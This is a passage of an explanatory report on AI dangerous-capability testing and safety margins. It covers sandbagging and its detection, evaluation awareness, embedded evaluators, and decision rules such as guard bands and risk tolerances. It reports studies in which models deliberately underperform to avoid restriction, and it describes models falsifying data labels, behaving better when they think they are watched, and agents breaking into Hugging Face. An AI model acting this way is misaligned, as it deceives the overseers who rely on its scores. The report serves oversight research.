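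Generous scoring adds to the problem. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per attempt and counted the attempt as a success if any was right. When they counted only the first or last submission from models that had received no feedback, success rates fell on most tests. A model that is right on its twelfth try is of little use to someone who can't tell which answer is right. Repeated attempts can also give an attacker away. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each professional-level hacking challenge to solve three-quarters of them. That might be practical for someone privately searching public code for flaws, but it would be risky against a live network.

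The main reply is that novices don't have to do the skilled work themselves. One competent person can remove the refusals from an open-weight model and post the result for everyone else to download, as people have already done with many models. Using a large token budget doesn't take much skill either, and it gets cheaper as token prices fall.

This reply is convincing about refusals, scaffolds and token budgets, which are cheap or easy to share. It is less convincing about expensive specialist training, because someone would have to pay for it and then give away the result. An outsider can't do such training on a closed model unless the developer sells a fine-tuning service or someone steals the weights. Anthropic's 2025 policy took both cases into account, but only for techniques within reach of a "moderately resourced group". METR's template sets a stricter standard, which is the kind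 of effort that a malicious actor with the full weights and code might make.

McFadyen and colleagues propose that evaluators report results across a wide range of budgets, to show what both people with few resources and well-funded groups could do. A developer could likewise report two scores for fine-tuning, one for a novice using public tools and one for a skilled team. If only the skilled team's score exceeds a cutoff meant for novices, the decision depends on how likely such a team is to share its work.

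## Deliberate underperformance on capability tests

Testers can rule out many innocent reasons for a low score by removing a model's refusals, giving it tools and fine-tuning it. A score that stays low may still be the result of deliberate underperformance, which is called sandbagging.

A model may hold back on its own, for instance because it has concluded that a high score would lead its developer to restrict or retrain it. Someone may also have told or trained it to hold back. And a developer can get a low score from a model that is doing its best, by choosing tests the model will probably fail, stopping runs early or reporting only the worst results. Careless testing can produce the same score, but a weak test counts as sandbagging only if the developer intends it to be weak. An ordinary refusal doesn't count, because testers can see it and adjust for it.

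A developer that suspects its model of deliberately underperforming can investigate the model. If the developer itself is lowering the score, only outsiders or its own employees can expose this.

### Why a few points are enough

Suppose a model would answer 85% of questions like OpenAI's 60 tacit-knowledge questions correctly, or 51 on average. To score below the cutoff of 48, it has to miss only four more. The standard error of its score is 4.6 percentage points, or about 2.8 questions, so a model of that ability would score 47 or less about 11% of the time even if it weren't deliberately underperforming. A model that would get 95% right has to miss ten more questions, which is almost six standard errors, so a tester with even a rough idea of its ability would notice.

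Testers can check for deliberate underperformance by giving a model the same questions twice, once with a reason to do badly and once without. If only four answers change and all four go from right to wrong, the evidence is weak, because chance alone would move all four in the same direction one time in eight. Underperformance is harder to hide on a longer test. On 1,000 questions, a model whose true score is 85% would have to lose 51 correct answers to fall below 80%, a drop of more than four standard errors.

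### Underperformance on request

In an early demonstration, *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, and the models largely kept their scores on general tests. They also trained smaller models to underperform. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites this work as evidence that a model, or the people controlling it, can set its scores almost arbitrarily.

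In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-Context Scheming* (2024), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave six models a reason to do badly on a test without telling them to. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), the model had the goal of advancing mathematics research and learned that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half the questions correctly. Three models did significantly worse when they had this reason to fail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 99% to 34%, OpenAI's o1's from 82% to 62%, and Claude 3 Opus's from 35% to 20%.

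*Lessons from a Chimp* compares such studies with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, when researchers read too much into striking anecdotes. A model that has just been given a goal and told of a threat to it may only be doing what the prompt seems to ask for. This is a fair objection to calling the model a schemer. It matters less to someone relying on the score, because the score is equally misleading whether the model has its own motives or is following a hint.

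OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on tests when instructed to, without being reliably detected. But GPT-5.6 Sol showed no underperformance on an internal coding test, even when OpenAI asked for it. Still, the evidence that leading models can underperform on request is strong, since several groups have found this in models from different companies. In a real evaluation, however, the developer usually writes the instructions.

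### Underperformance without instructions

Apollo Research and OpenAI tested the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). In one scenario, the model read a document saying that a model that did too well in chemistry would not be deployed. Nobody told it to avoid being held back from deployment, but in a published example o3 reasoned that it should get some answers wrong to stay under the limit.

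OpenAI then trained the models to reason about explicit rules against deception. Across 26 kinds of test, covert misbehavior by o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. In a sandbagging test that gave the model no goal, the retrained o4-mini underperformed in none of 600 samples. After more training aimed at capability, it underperformed in 14 of 600 (2.3%, 95% interval 1.4% to 3.9%). In many of these cases, the model reasoned about how the test was graded and what would satisfy the grader.

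A model that sandbags in 2.3% of runs would barely lower its average score, and taking its most common answer over many attempts would remove nearly all of the effect. To stay below a cutoff, a model has to hold back consistently. These experiments didn't find consistent sandbagging in models without instructions, but they did find that further training can partly undo a fix.

The evidence on Astra is less direct. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research tested a near-final version for three days in six environments designed to elicit deception or sabotage. In a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the prompt explained the harm that false data would cause, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. The UK's AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research unprompted. These results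 are encouraging about honesty, but neither group tested whether Astra holds back on biology or hacking questions.

They are also hard to interpret because a model may recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. When OpenAI simulated its employees' coding work, Astra's written reasoning showed signs of this in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original work sessions was 0.76%. In Apollo's tests, Astra's rate was 41.1% at one high setting for reasoning effort and 50.6% at the maximum. GPT-5.5's rate was 27.7% at the first of these settings. The true rates could be higher, since a model can recognize a test without writing that down.

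Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior under these conditions were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. Earlier in 2026 it had declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6, according to its list of assessments, *Scheming research*. Its caution has some experimental support. In the 2025 study, o3 and o4-mini misbehaved less when they believed they were being tested than when they didn't, so good behavior in a test may not carry over to normal use.

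A multiple-choice virology exam is obviously a capability test, but a model that recognizes it as one will usually try to do well. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favored the grader's preferences as reinforcement learning continued. Such a model would deliberately underperform only if it judged that the grader preferred a low score. Recognizing the test is more worrying if the model has a goal of avoiding restrictions and has learned that high scores lead to them. It could learn this from published safety frameworks, since much of its training data comes from the public internet.

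### Looking for hidden ability

The easiest check is to compare a score with the model's other results. This can help testers find suspicious scores, but it can't explain them. Astra scored 0.0% on a protein-binding test where the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. Each task had five candidates, one of which was correct, so picking one at random would have scored about 20%. A zero from a stronger model is the kind of anomaly this check is meant to find. Astra may well not have underperformed deliberately, since it didn't know how many candidates were correct and may have chosen several or none. The helpful-only version also scored zero, and OpenAI is retiring the test because of other flaws.

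A better comparison changes only what the model believes about the test. *Propensities Please* (2026) gives a model harmless questions with and without a note saying they belong to a dangerous-capability test. If the model does worse with the note, it is reacting to the label rather than to the difficulty of the questions. In this experiment, a system prompt also told the model to underperform on dangerous-capability tests, so any drop would show that the method can detect sandbagging in a model instructed to do it, but not how common sandbagging is.

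*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried a test that clinical psychologists use to detect exaggerated memory problems. Someone who doesn't know the answers to multiple-choice questions will still get some right by guessing, so someone who scores significantly below chance must know at least some of the answers and be avoiding them. The method failed on small language models because they favored certain positions in the list of options instead of avoiding the right answer. The follow-up on option order found that Llama-3-8B chose options E and F 58% of the time. Testers could look for this kind of pattern even when accuracy seems normal.

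Neither method would help much with a near miss. On 60 four-option questions, guessing gives 15 correct answers on average, and a model would have to get nine or fewer right to score significantly below chance. A model that gets 47 right when it could have got 51 is far above that cutoff.

Fine-tuning on the task is more promising, because it can bring out an ability even if no one has detected that the model is hiding it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study by AISI researchers and others, tested this and other methods in a contest between two teams. The red team trained five models, some to underperform on certain tests and others as honest decoys. The blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tests, and state its confidence in each case.

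The blue team couldn't reliably tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones. Methods based only on the models' answers failed. Probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, had looked more promising, but they failed on the red team's models too. Training worked much better. A single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance. But training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

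That ambiguity matters much less for deciding whether a model is over a threshold than for catching a dishonest model. If training on one example takes a model from 78% to 84%, an attacker who can fine-tune it could also get 84%, whatever the reason for the first score. The more serious limitation is that the method needs correct demonstrations. Testers have these for laboratory troubleshooting, but often not for OpenAI's Critical level in biology, which concerns novel threats. The red team's models were also artificial, and a model that learned during its own training to hold back might respond differently.

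Tice and colleagues (2024) tested a method that uses a model's internals and doesn't need demonstrations. They added random noise to the model's weights, which normally makes it perform worse, and found that some sandbagging models improved. An improvement would be a good reason to investigate, but the lack of one would be weak evidence that a model isn't sandbagging, since nobody has shown that the method works on every kind of hidden ability.

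### The developer's choices

A developer can get a low score without a deceptive model or altered numbers by running several tests and publishing only the lowest result. The model whose true score is 85% has an 11% chance of scoring below the cutoff on any one test of 60 questions. If its developer gives it five equally good tests with different questions, the chance that it scores below the cutoff on at least one is 43%. With ten tests, the chance is 67%.

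Companies select their results when they want high scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on a popular leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. No public evidence shows that a developer has selected low scores on a dangerous-capability test or trained a model to fail one. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, admitting in 2015 that their software detected official emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on the road.

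AI companies mostly choose their own tests, set the cutoffs and decide when to retire a test. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four biology tests for the High level because models may have saturated them. Astra scores above the cutoff on both if refusals are counted as successes. Without them, it would be above the cutoff on one of the two remaining tests, instead of three of four. Saturation is a good reason to retire a test, and OpenAI classed Astra as High anyway. But a developer that wanted its models to look less risky could retire the same tests and also cite saturation.

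A low score can also reduce the amount of testing. OpenAI didn't run its biology tests for the Critical level on GPT-6 Luna, because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all four High tests. This is a sensible way to save effort if the scores reflect what the model can do, but a model that sandbagged on the first set of tests would also avoid the second.

California's SB 53 forbids developers above its compute threshold from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. Large developers also may not misrepresent how they follow their own safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that published one low score and concealed four high ones might violate the law, but one that honestly chose too hard a test would not. To prove concealment, the state would have to learn about the four high scores,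 probably from an employee, and SB 53 protects whistleblowers.

The European Commission can fine a developer that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice also commit to minimizing the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, such as by sandbagging. These rules make lying riskier, but a regulator still has to know what information to request.

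### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers mostly saw what developers chose to send them. For METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided remote access to the final model and a version without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire (METR, 2026). METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR could test the model thoroughly with this access, but it could not check OpenAI's unpublished runs.

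Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that examining a model once it is finished comes too late. Its main example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, long before testers would have seen a final version. Apollo Research wants evaluators to have the same access as employees.

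Anthropic has gone furthest toward this. In October 2026, its *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like" access for a six-person team from METR. The team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them. METR publishes its own conclusions, which Anthropic can't veto. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

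OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, examining whether models try to undermine their own alignment or controls during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week, on-site review of how well the company's alignment evaluations capture deception and similar behavior. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research can also publicly explain the limits it worked under, so readers can learn which questions it couldn't investigate.

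In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears much more restrictive than that. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), also concludes that the program doesn't meet Altman's commitment, though he praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to let them in.

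Embedded evaluators should be better at exposing sandbagging by a developer than by a model. Someone with access to internal records can find unpublished results, or training data that rewarded wrong answers. But that person has the same imperfect tools as the company for finding out whether a model is holding back. The published scopes of the Apollo Research and Transluce pilots concern alignment, not whether a model's biology score is too low. Both companies' programs are voluntary, and the annual audits that Illinois will require don't begin until 2028.

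### What a low score is worth

Suppose half the models a developer tests are above a capability threshold, and the test has the invented error rates used earlier (10% false positives and 20% false negatives) when no model hides its ability. If some of the models above the threshold hide their ability well enough to score below the cutoff, a low score becomes weaker evidence that a model is below the threshold.

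| Share of models above the threshold that hide it | Chance that a model with a low score is above the threshold |
|---|---|
| 0% | 18% |
| 10% | 24% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 100% | 53% |

In the first row, a low score reduces the chance that the model is above the threshold from 50% to 18%. Most of that reassurance remains if one in ten models above the threshold sandbags, but none remains if they all do. Sandbagging doesn't weaken the evidence from a high score in the same way.

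Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth for current models. The results without instructions suggest a row near the top of the table, but they come from a few artificial scenarios and from models that often recognized a test. Even without knowing which row is right, a developer can get better evidence by fine-tuning the model on correct answers and using the higher of the scores from before and after. If the model still scores far below the cutoff, does equally badly on related tests, and outsiders have seen every run, the result is good evidence that it lacks the ability.

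GPT-6 Sol scored 79.2% against a cutoff of 80%. Because of measurement error, that score was already almost no evidence of safety, so sandbagging hardly changes the conclusion. Sandbagging matters more for a model that scores ten points below a cutoff on a long test. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large, so the score would be reassuring if testers could be sure that the model and its developer had both tried to get a good score.

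## Safety margins and decisions under uncertainty

A developer has to decide whether to add safeguards to a model even when tests can't show whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. Waiting for better evidence has the same effect as deciding against safeguards, because people use the model without them in the meantime. The developer can decide by comparing the downsides of safeguards with the harm the safeguards would probably prevent.

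### The expected-cost rule

Let p be the probability that a model is above the threshold. Let H be the expected harm that safeguards would prevent if it is, and K the cost of the safeguards, including delay and the harmless requests that a more cautious model refuses. The developer pays K whether or not the model is dangerous, so safeguards are worth it if

p × H > K, or equivalently p > K/H

If safeguards cost $5 million and would prevent $50 million of expected harm from a model above the threshold (these numbers are invented), then K/H, the ratio of cost to harm prevented, is 10%. The developer should add the safeguards to any model with more than a 10% chance of being above the threshold.

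A test score has to become a probability before the developer can use this rule. Suppose that errors in the score follow a bell curve and that the developer knew nothing about the model before the test. Then

p = Φ((S − C)/SE)

where S is the score, C is the cutoff, SE is the standard error, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given number of standard deviations.

On OpenAI's 60-question test, which has an 80% cutoff, GPT-6 Sol scored 79.2% with a standard error of 5.2 points. That is 0.15 standard errors below the cutoff, which gives a 44% chance that its true score is at least 80%. GPT-6 Luna scored 69.2% with a standard error of 6.0 points, which is 1.8 standard errors below the cutoff and gives a chance of about 3.5%. If safeguards are worth applying when this chance is above 10%, Sol gets them and Luna doesn't. This example applies the rule to a single test, and OpenAI did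 not decide this way.

The rule can also be written as a distance below the cutoff. The developer adds safeguards if

S > C − z × SE

where z is the number of standard errors that matches the chosen probability. For 10%, z is 1.28, and the line falls at 72.6%. A model with 44 correct answers out of 60 gets safeguards, and one with 43 doesn't. The safety margin here is 7.4 points, but it would be only 2.2 points on a test with 600 questions.

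An allowance for improvements after the test (G in the elicitation rule) is also subtracted from the cutoff. An allowance of 4 points lowers the cutoff to 68.3%, so Luna gets safeguards too.

### How the prior and the harm estimate change the answer

Developers usually do know something about a model before they test it. They have seen its results on related tests, its performance during training and the scores of its siblings. Suppose this evidence leads a developer to expect a score of M, with a standard deviation of T. The best estimate after the test is an average of S and M, each weighted by its precision:

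(S/SE² + M/T²) / (1/SE² + 1/T²)

The standard deviation of this estimate is 1/√(1/SE² + 1/T²). With T at 5 points, the chances of being above the cutoff are as follows.

| Score expected before the test | Chance for a score of 79.2% | Chance for a score of 69.2% |
|---|---|---|
| No expectation | 44% | 3.5% |
| 70% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 46% | 12% |
| 85% | 73% | 35% |

At a 10% limit, a developer that expected 70% would leave both models without safeguards, and one that expected 80% or more would apply them to both. The expectation can matter more than a ten-point difference in scores. Sol's result on the virology test, about seven standard errors above the cutoff, is a reason to expect a high score. A developer should write down its expectation before the test, ideally with an outside evaluator, so that it can't adjust the expectation to fit the score.

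The harm estimate is even less certain. The $50 million could come from assuming that an unprotected model above the threshold adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack causing $100 billion in damage, and that safeguards would prevent half of such attacks. If the added chance is 1 in 100, the limit falls from 10% to 1%, and Luna gets safeguards. If it is 1 in 10,000, safeguards prevent only $5 million of expected harm, just enough to cover their cost even when a model is certain to be above the threshold.

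| Harm prevented, relative to cost | Add safeguards above this probability | Line on the 60-question test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 80.0% |
| 10 times | 10% | 72.6% |
| 100 times | 1% | 65.7% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 60.5% |

The line moves fairly slowly once the harm is large. A tenfold increase in harm lowers it by about seven points, and another tenfold increase lowers it by about five, so a rough harm estimate can still produce a usable margin.

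The bottom rows depend heavily on the bell curve, though, which describes chance errors but not failures of the test. Suppose half the models like this one are above the threshold, and one in 20 of those scores very low because of weak elicitation or sandbagging. Even a very low score then leaves at least about a 5% chance that the model is above the threshold. Widening the margin would not help, so a developer with a 1% limit would have to add safeguards whatever the score, unless it found better evidence than the test.

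### Guard bands in metrology

Metrology, the science of measurement, has a standard way to handle results near a limit. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) also known as JCGM 106, distinguishes two limits. The tolerance limit applies to the true value of the quantity being measured, such as the amount of mercury in a water sample, and the acceptance limit applies to the measured value. The distance between them is called a guard band.

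The simplest rule has no guard band. An inspector accepts every item whose measured value is within the tolerance limit, and the buyer and seller share the consequences of mistakes. For an item measured right at the limit, the decision can be wrong up to 50% of the time. Sol's 44% is close to this worst case.

Moving the acceptance limit changes who bears the risk. OIML calls the chance of accepting a bad item the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. An inspector who wants to protect consumers sets the acceptance limit inside the permitted range, often with a guard band of two standard errors, which keeps the chance that an accepted item is bad to at most 2.3%. With that guard band on the 60-question test, a model would have to score below about 68% to avoid safeguards, and Luna's score would be a little over a point too high.

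Police enforcing a speed limit do the opposite, because they want strong evidence before they punish anyone. In the guide's example, the limit is 100 km/h and the radar gun has a standard error of 2%, so the police should issue a ticket only at 107 km/h or more to be 99.9% sure that the driver was speeding. If AI developers got the same benefit of the doubt, they would have to add safeguards only when a model answered at least 55 of 60 questions correctly, and a model that answered 51 (85%) would get none.

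Statistics can't determine how a model should be treated. OIML regards the choice of limits as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of error. A mistaken speeding ticket harms the driver, while failing to ticket someone driving at 103 km/h probably does little damage. Failing to catch a dangerous model does more harm than restricting a safe one, and the public bears that harm, which is a reason to put the guard band below the cutoff.

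A regulator could instead require a more precise measurement. The guide describes a rule for checking measuring instruments that has no guard band but limits the uncertainty of the check to a third of the permitted error. A regulator could similarly refuse to consider a biology score unless two standard errors were at most 3 points. With an 80% cutoff, the test would need about 700 questions.

The comparison with water testing is limited because the guide assumes that the item has a single measurable property and that someone has already corrected for every known systematic error. An AI system can refuse to answer test questions or become more capable after the test, and a guard band doesn't account for either because it covers only chance errors.

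### Margin rules in company policies and the EU Code

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, creates a safety margin by giving each critical capability level an "alert threshold", designed to flag that a model may reach the critical level before Google next assesses it. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that the framework's glossary puts the alert threshold marginally below the critical level, and that the April version was still the newest in late September.

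When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually includes safeguards. But if Google finds the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may move the alert threshold instead. It may also adjust the threshold or test more often if rapid progress makes its "safety buffer" too small. Moving a badly placed threshold is reasonable, but outsiders can't easily tell whether that is why Google moved it, because Google doesn't disclose the size of the buffer.

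Google's framework treats a model as an acceptable risk if the assessment finds that it has reached neither a critical level nor a "tracked" level, a lower tier for significant but less severe harm. A model between the alert threshold and the critical level can therefore be judged acceptable, even though it has a response plan. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies some safeguards before models reach critical levels, as part of normal development.

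Google wants more caution about misuse than about models speeding up AI research. Tests for misuse have to allow for attackers who may work much harder than Google's testers to bring out a dangerous ability. Google doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so it can judge the speedup from its own experience.

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, keeping the lighter safeguards required a report making an affirmative case that the model was "sufficiently far away" from a threshold. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. The report had to cover the most likely and serious ways to misuse the model and explain why the tests had come out as they did. The policy's fourfold and six-month figures determined only when to test again and did not define "sufficiently far away."

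Anthropic has since replaced that text several times and lists version 3.4, effective July 2026, as its newest. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, expresses many of its conclusions as probabilities in words. For example, it describes a certain kind of severe hidden misalignment as "very unlikely". This is more informative than a pass or fail, but nobody can compare "very unlikely" with K/H without knowing whether it means 5% or 0.1%.

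The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) is the most explicit about what a safety margin is for. Companies that sign it must include an "appropriate" margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for three kinds of uncertainty: capabilities may improve after the assessment, the assessment may be wrong (for example, because of weak elicitation), and safeguards may fail or users may get around them. For the second, companies should also consider how accurate similar assessments have been.

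The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also requires a company to act before going ahead if a risk is unacceptable or if the company can reasonably foresee that it soon will be. If a developer's model is two points below a cutoff, and its models typically gain three points in the months after release, the developer would find it hard to argue that it couldn't foresee that the model would cross it.

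| Document | Description of the margin | Size of the margin | Related numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2026 | Alert threshold below each critical level | Not stated | None |
| Anthropic, 2025 | "Sufficiently far away" | Not stated | Test again after 4 times the effective compute or six months |
| EU Code, 2025 | "Appropriate" for the risk | Not stated | None |

None of the three specifies a number for the margin, and neither does OpenAI's commitment to "appropriate safety margins". This is understandable, because a fixed number of points would not suit every test. The same 10% rule gives a margin of 7.4 points on a 60-question test and 2.2 points on a 600-question test. Companies could instead publish the highest probability they would accept, without safeguards, that a model is above a threshold. That number would apply to any test and to expert judgment.

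For each model, signatories to the Code must give the EU's AI Office a report that details their safety margins and the conditions under which their reasons for going ahead would no longer hold. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, companies only have to publish summaries of these reports, so European officials may be able to check margins that outside researchers can't.

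### Ruling danger out or ruling it in

A policy can require safeguards unless the developer shows that a model is below the threshold, or it can require them only once someone shows that the model is above it. The choice makes no difference for a model far from the threshold, but it can determine whether a model just below the threshold must have safeguards.

Suppose each side needs 95% confidence to prove its case. On the 60-question test, a developer can rule the danger out if the model gets 42 or fewer right, and someone else can rule it in if the model gets 53 or more right. For scores from 43 to 52, neither side can prove its case, so the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Sol is in the middle of this range. Luna is just outside it, because this standard allows a 5% chance of error in one direction, which makes it easier to meet than a two-sided 95% interval. With four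 times as many questions, the range would be about half as wide in percentage terms.

The burden of proof also affects how well developers test. If someone has to prove that a model is above the threshold, the developer benefits from a short test. Suppose the threshold is a score of 80%. A model whose true score is exactly 80% would get every question right on a 13-question test about 5.5% of the time, so even a perfect score couldn't show with 95% confidence that a model was above the threshold. A developer that has to rule the danger out has a reason to pay for a better test, because a short one makes that harder to do.

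Anthropic's 2025 policy put the burden of proof on the company, and the EU Code similarly requires signatories to justify why a risk is acceptable. The Code also endorses the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess, but the only specific step it derives from this is that companies should consider current trends when they identify risks. Google's framework comes closer to requiring evidence of danger, since it accepts the risk when an assessment indicates that a model hasn't reached any critical level. However, its alert thresholds allow a model to receive a response plan before it reaches one.

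Ruling out danger is hard and becomes harder as models improve. A developer can't test every possible route to a weapon. Anthropic anticipated that there might be a "substantial period" when it couldn't rule out the danger, even though its models were not demonstrably close to a threshold. During such a period, users would face extra refusals and delays from models that might be harmless.

The expected-cost rule avoids both extremes by setting the standard of proof according to the stakes. Safeguards with a low K, such as more monitoring, make sense even when the probability of harm is small. Withholding a model has a much higher K and needs stronger evidence, unless the potential harm is also much greater. The potential harm is greater when a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can undo the release, so the developer should first have to rule out the danger more convincingly.

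### How much risk is acceptable?

A company could start from the risk it will accept instead of comparing costs. Suppose it will tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that its models enable an attack killing thousands of people. If an unprotected model above the threshold would create a 1 in 1,000 chance, the company can accept at most a 10% probability that the model is above the threshold. If it releases five such models a year, their risks add up, and the limit for each falls to 2%. A company that judges each model separately could therefore approve all five and still exceed the total risk it meant to accept.

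Other industries publish limits like this. Koessler and colleagues report that the UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between limits like these, many industries require companies to reduce a risk unless the cost would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. If "grossly disproportionate" meant more than three times the benefit, the 10% limit in the dollar example would fall to 3.3%, and Luna, at 3.5%, would get safeguards. Critics argue that this approach is vague and can make companies too cautious and hold back innovation.

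AI companies have mostly not said how much risk they would tolerate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The frameworks often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without a way to measure them.

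Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated risk tolerance still has one, implied by the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders can't examine it. Publishing the tolerance would also make it obvious when the company relaxed its standards. They found that several companies judge their models' risk relative to competitors' models. This makes some sense, because safeguards prevent less harm if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. But if every company reasons this way, standards could slip across the whole industry, with each company citing the others to justify weaker safeguards.

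The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do, and they depend partly on the assessors' subjective judgments. A low score might also reflect honest ignorance, since estimates of AI risk are still poor. Koessler and colleagues warn that strict limits could encourage companies to produce artificially low risk estimates, and they want risk limits to inform decisions without determining them.

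That is a good argument against letting a single estimate decide whether a company releases a model. It is a weaker argument for keeping the tolerance secret, because the tolerance is a value judgment that doesn't depend on how accurately anyone can estimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to make that judgment. The EU Code leaves it to companies, but CSET points out that they must define their risk tiers in advance, which stops them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release.

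### Does a margin only move the line?

One objection to safety margins is that they replace one arbitrary line with another. If a score of 79% is too close to a line at 80%, then a score of 72% seems too close to a line at 72.6%, and the same problem arises wherever the line is moved.

The 72.6% line doesn't need a second margin below it, so there is no regress. Its position already accounts for the uncertainty about the model's true score, and a second margin would count that uncertainty twice. The 80% cutoff applies to the true score, which nobody knows, while the 72.6% line applies to the measured score, which the developer knows exactly. Under the original assumptions, a model that scores just below 80% has nearly a 50% chance of truly being above the cutoff, compared with about 10% for one that scores just below 72.6%.

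The objection is right that a margin doesn't make the test better at telling models apart. The margin reduces false negatives but increases false positives. The table compares a model exactly at the cutoff with one ten points below it.

| Correct answers that trigger safeguards | True score 80%: chance of no safeguards | True score 70%: chance of safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 48 or more (no margin) | 42% | 6% |
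| 44 or more (10% rule) | 8% | 34% |
| 41 or more (two standard errors) | 1% | 67% |

With the widest margin, the developer would add safeguards to two-thirds of models whose true score is 70%. This margin is justified only if a false negative does much more harm than a false positive. More evidence can reduce both kinds of error. On a test with 240 questions, the 10% rule would miss the model at the cutoff about 9% of the time and flag the weaker model less than 2% of the time.

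A company that sets its own cutoffs could also cancel out a margin by raising the cutoff. If a new rule requires it to stay seven points below the cutoff, it can raise the cutoff by seven points and treat its models as before. A regulator has to look at the cutoff and the margin together, and at any change to either.

A margin also leaves the jump in duties just as large. Under the 10% rule, a model with 43 correct answers gets no extra safeguards and one with 44 gets all of them, so a developer trying to avoid the cost would now aim for 43 instead of 47. That would do less harm than before if the model really were weaker, but the developer would gain just as much by staying below the threshold. Only a smaller jump in duties would reduce that incentive.

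## How AI companies have decided cases near their own thresholds

Developers have not published numbers for their safety margins, so their decisions in cases where a model's results were unclear are the best guide to how much doubt they tolerate. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all faced such cases since 2025, mostly involving biology, hacking and the automation of AI research.

### Claude Opus 4

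Anthropic's 2025 policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the ordinary level. ASL-3 added protections against theft of the model's weights and against people with modest resources and expertise who wanted help with chemical or biological weapons. To keep a new model at ASL-2, Anthropic had to show that the model was far enough below the threshold for ASL-3.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025. In one of the company's trials, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those using Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic had not established that the model was over the threshold. But it couldn't rule this out, as it had done for its earlier models, so it applied ASL-3. It left Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released the same day, at ASL-2.

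The main new protection against misuse was a set of classifiers that screened users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous material and blocked it. Anthropic's researchers had reported in January 2025 that a version of these classifiers added about 24% to the computation needed to run a model and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that putting ASL-3 in place had been a reasonable burden on the company.

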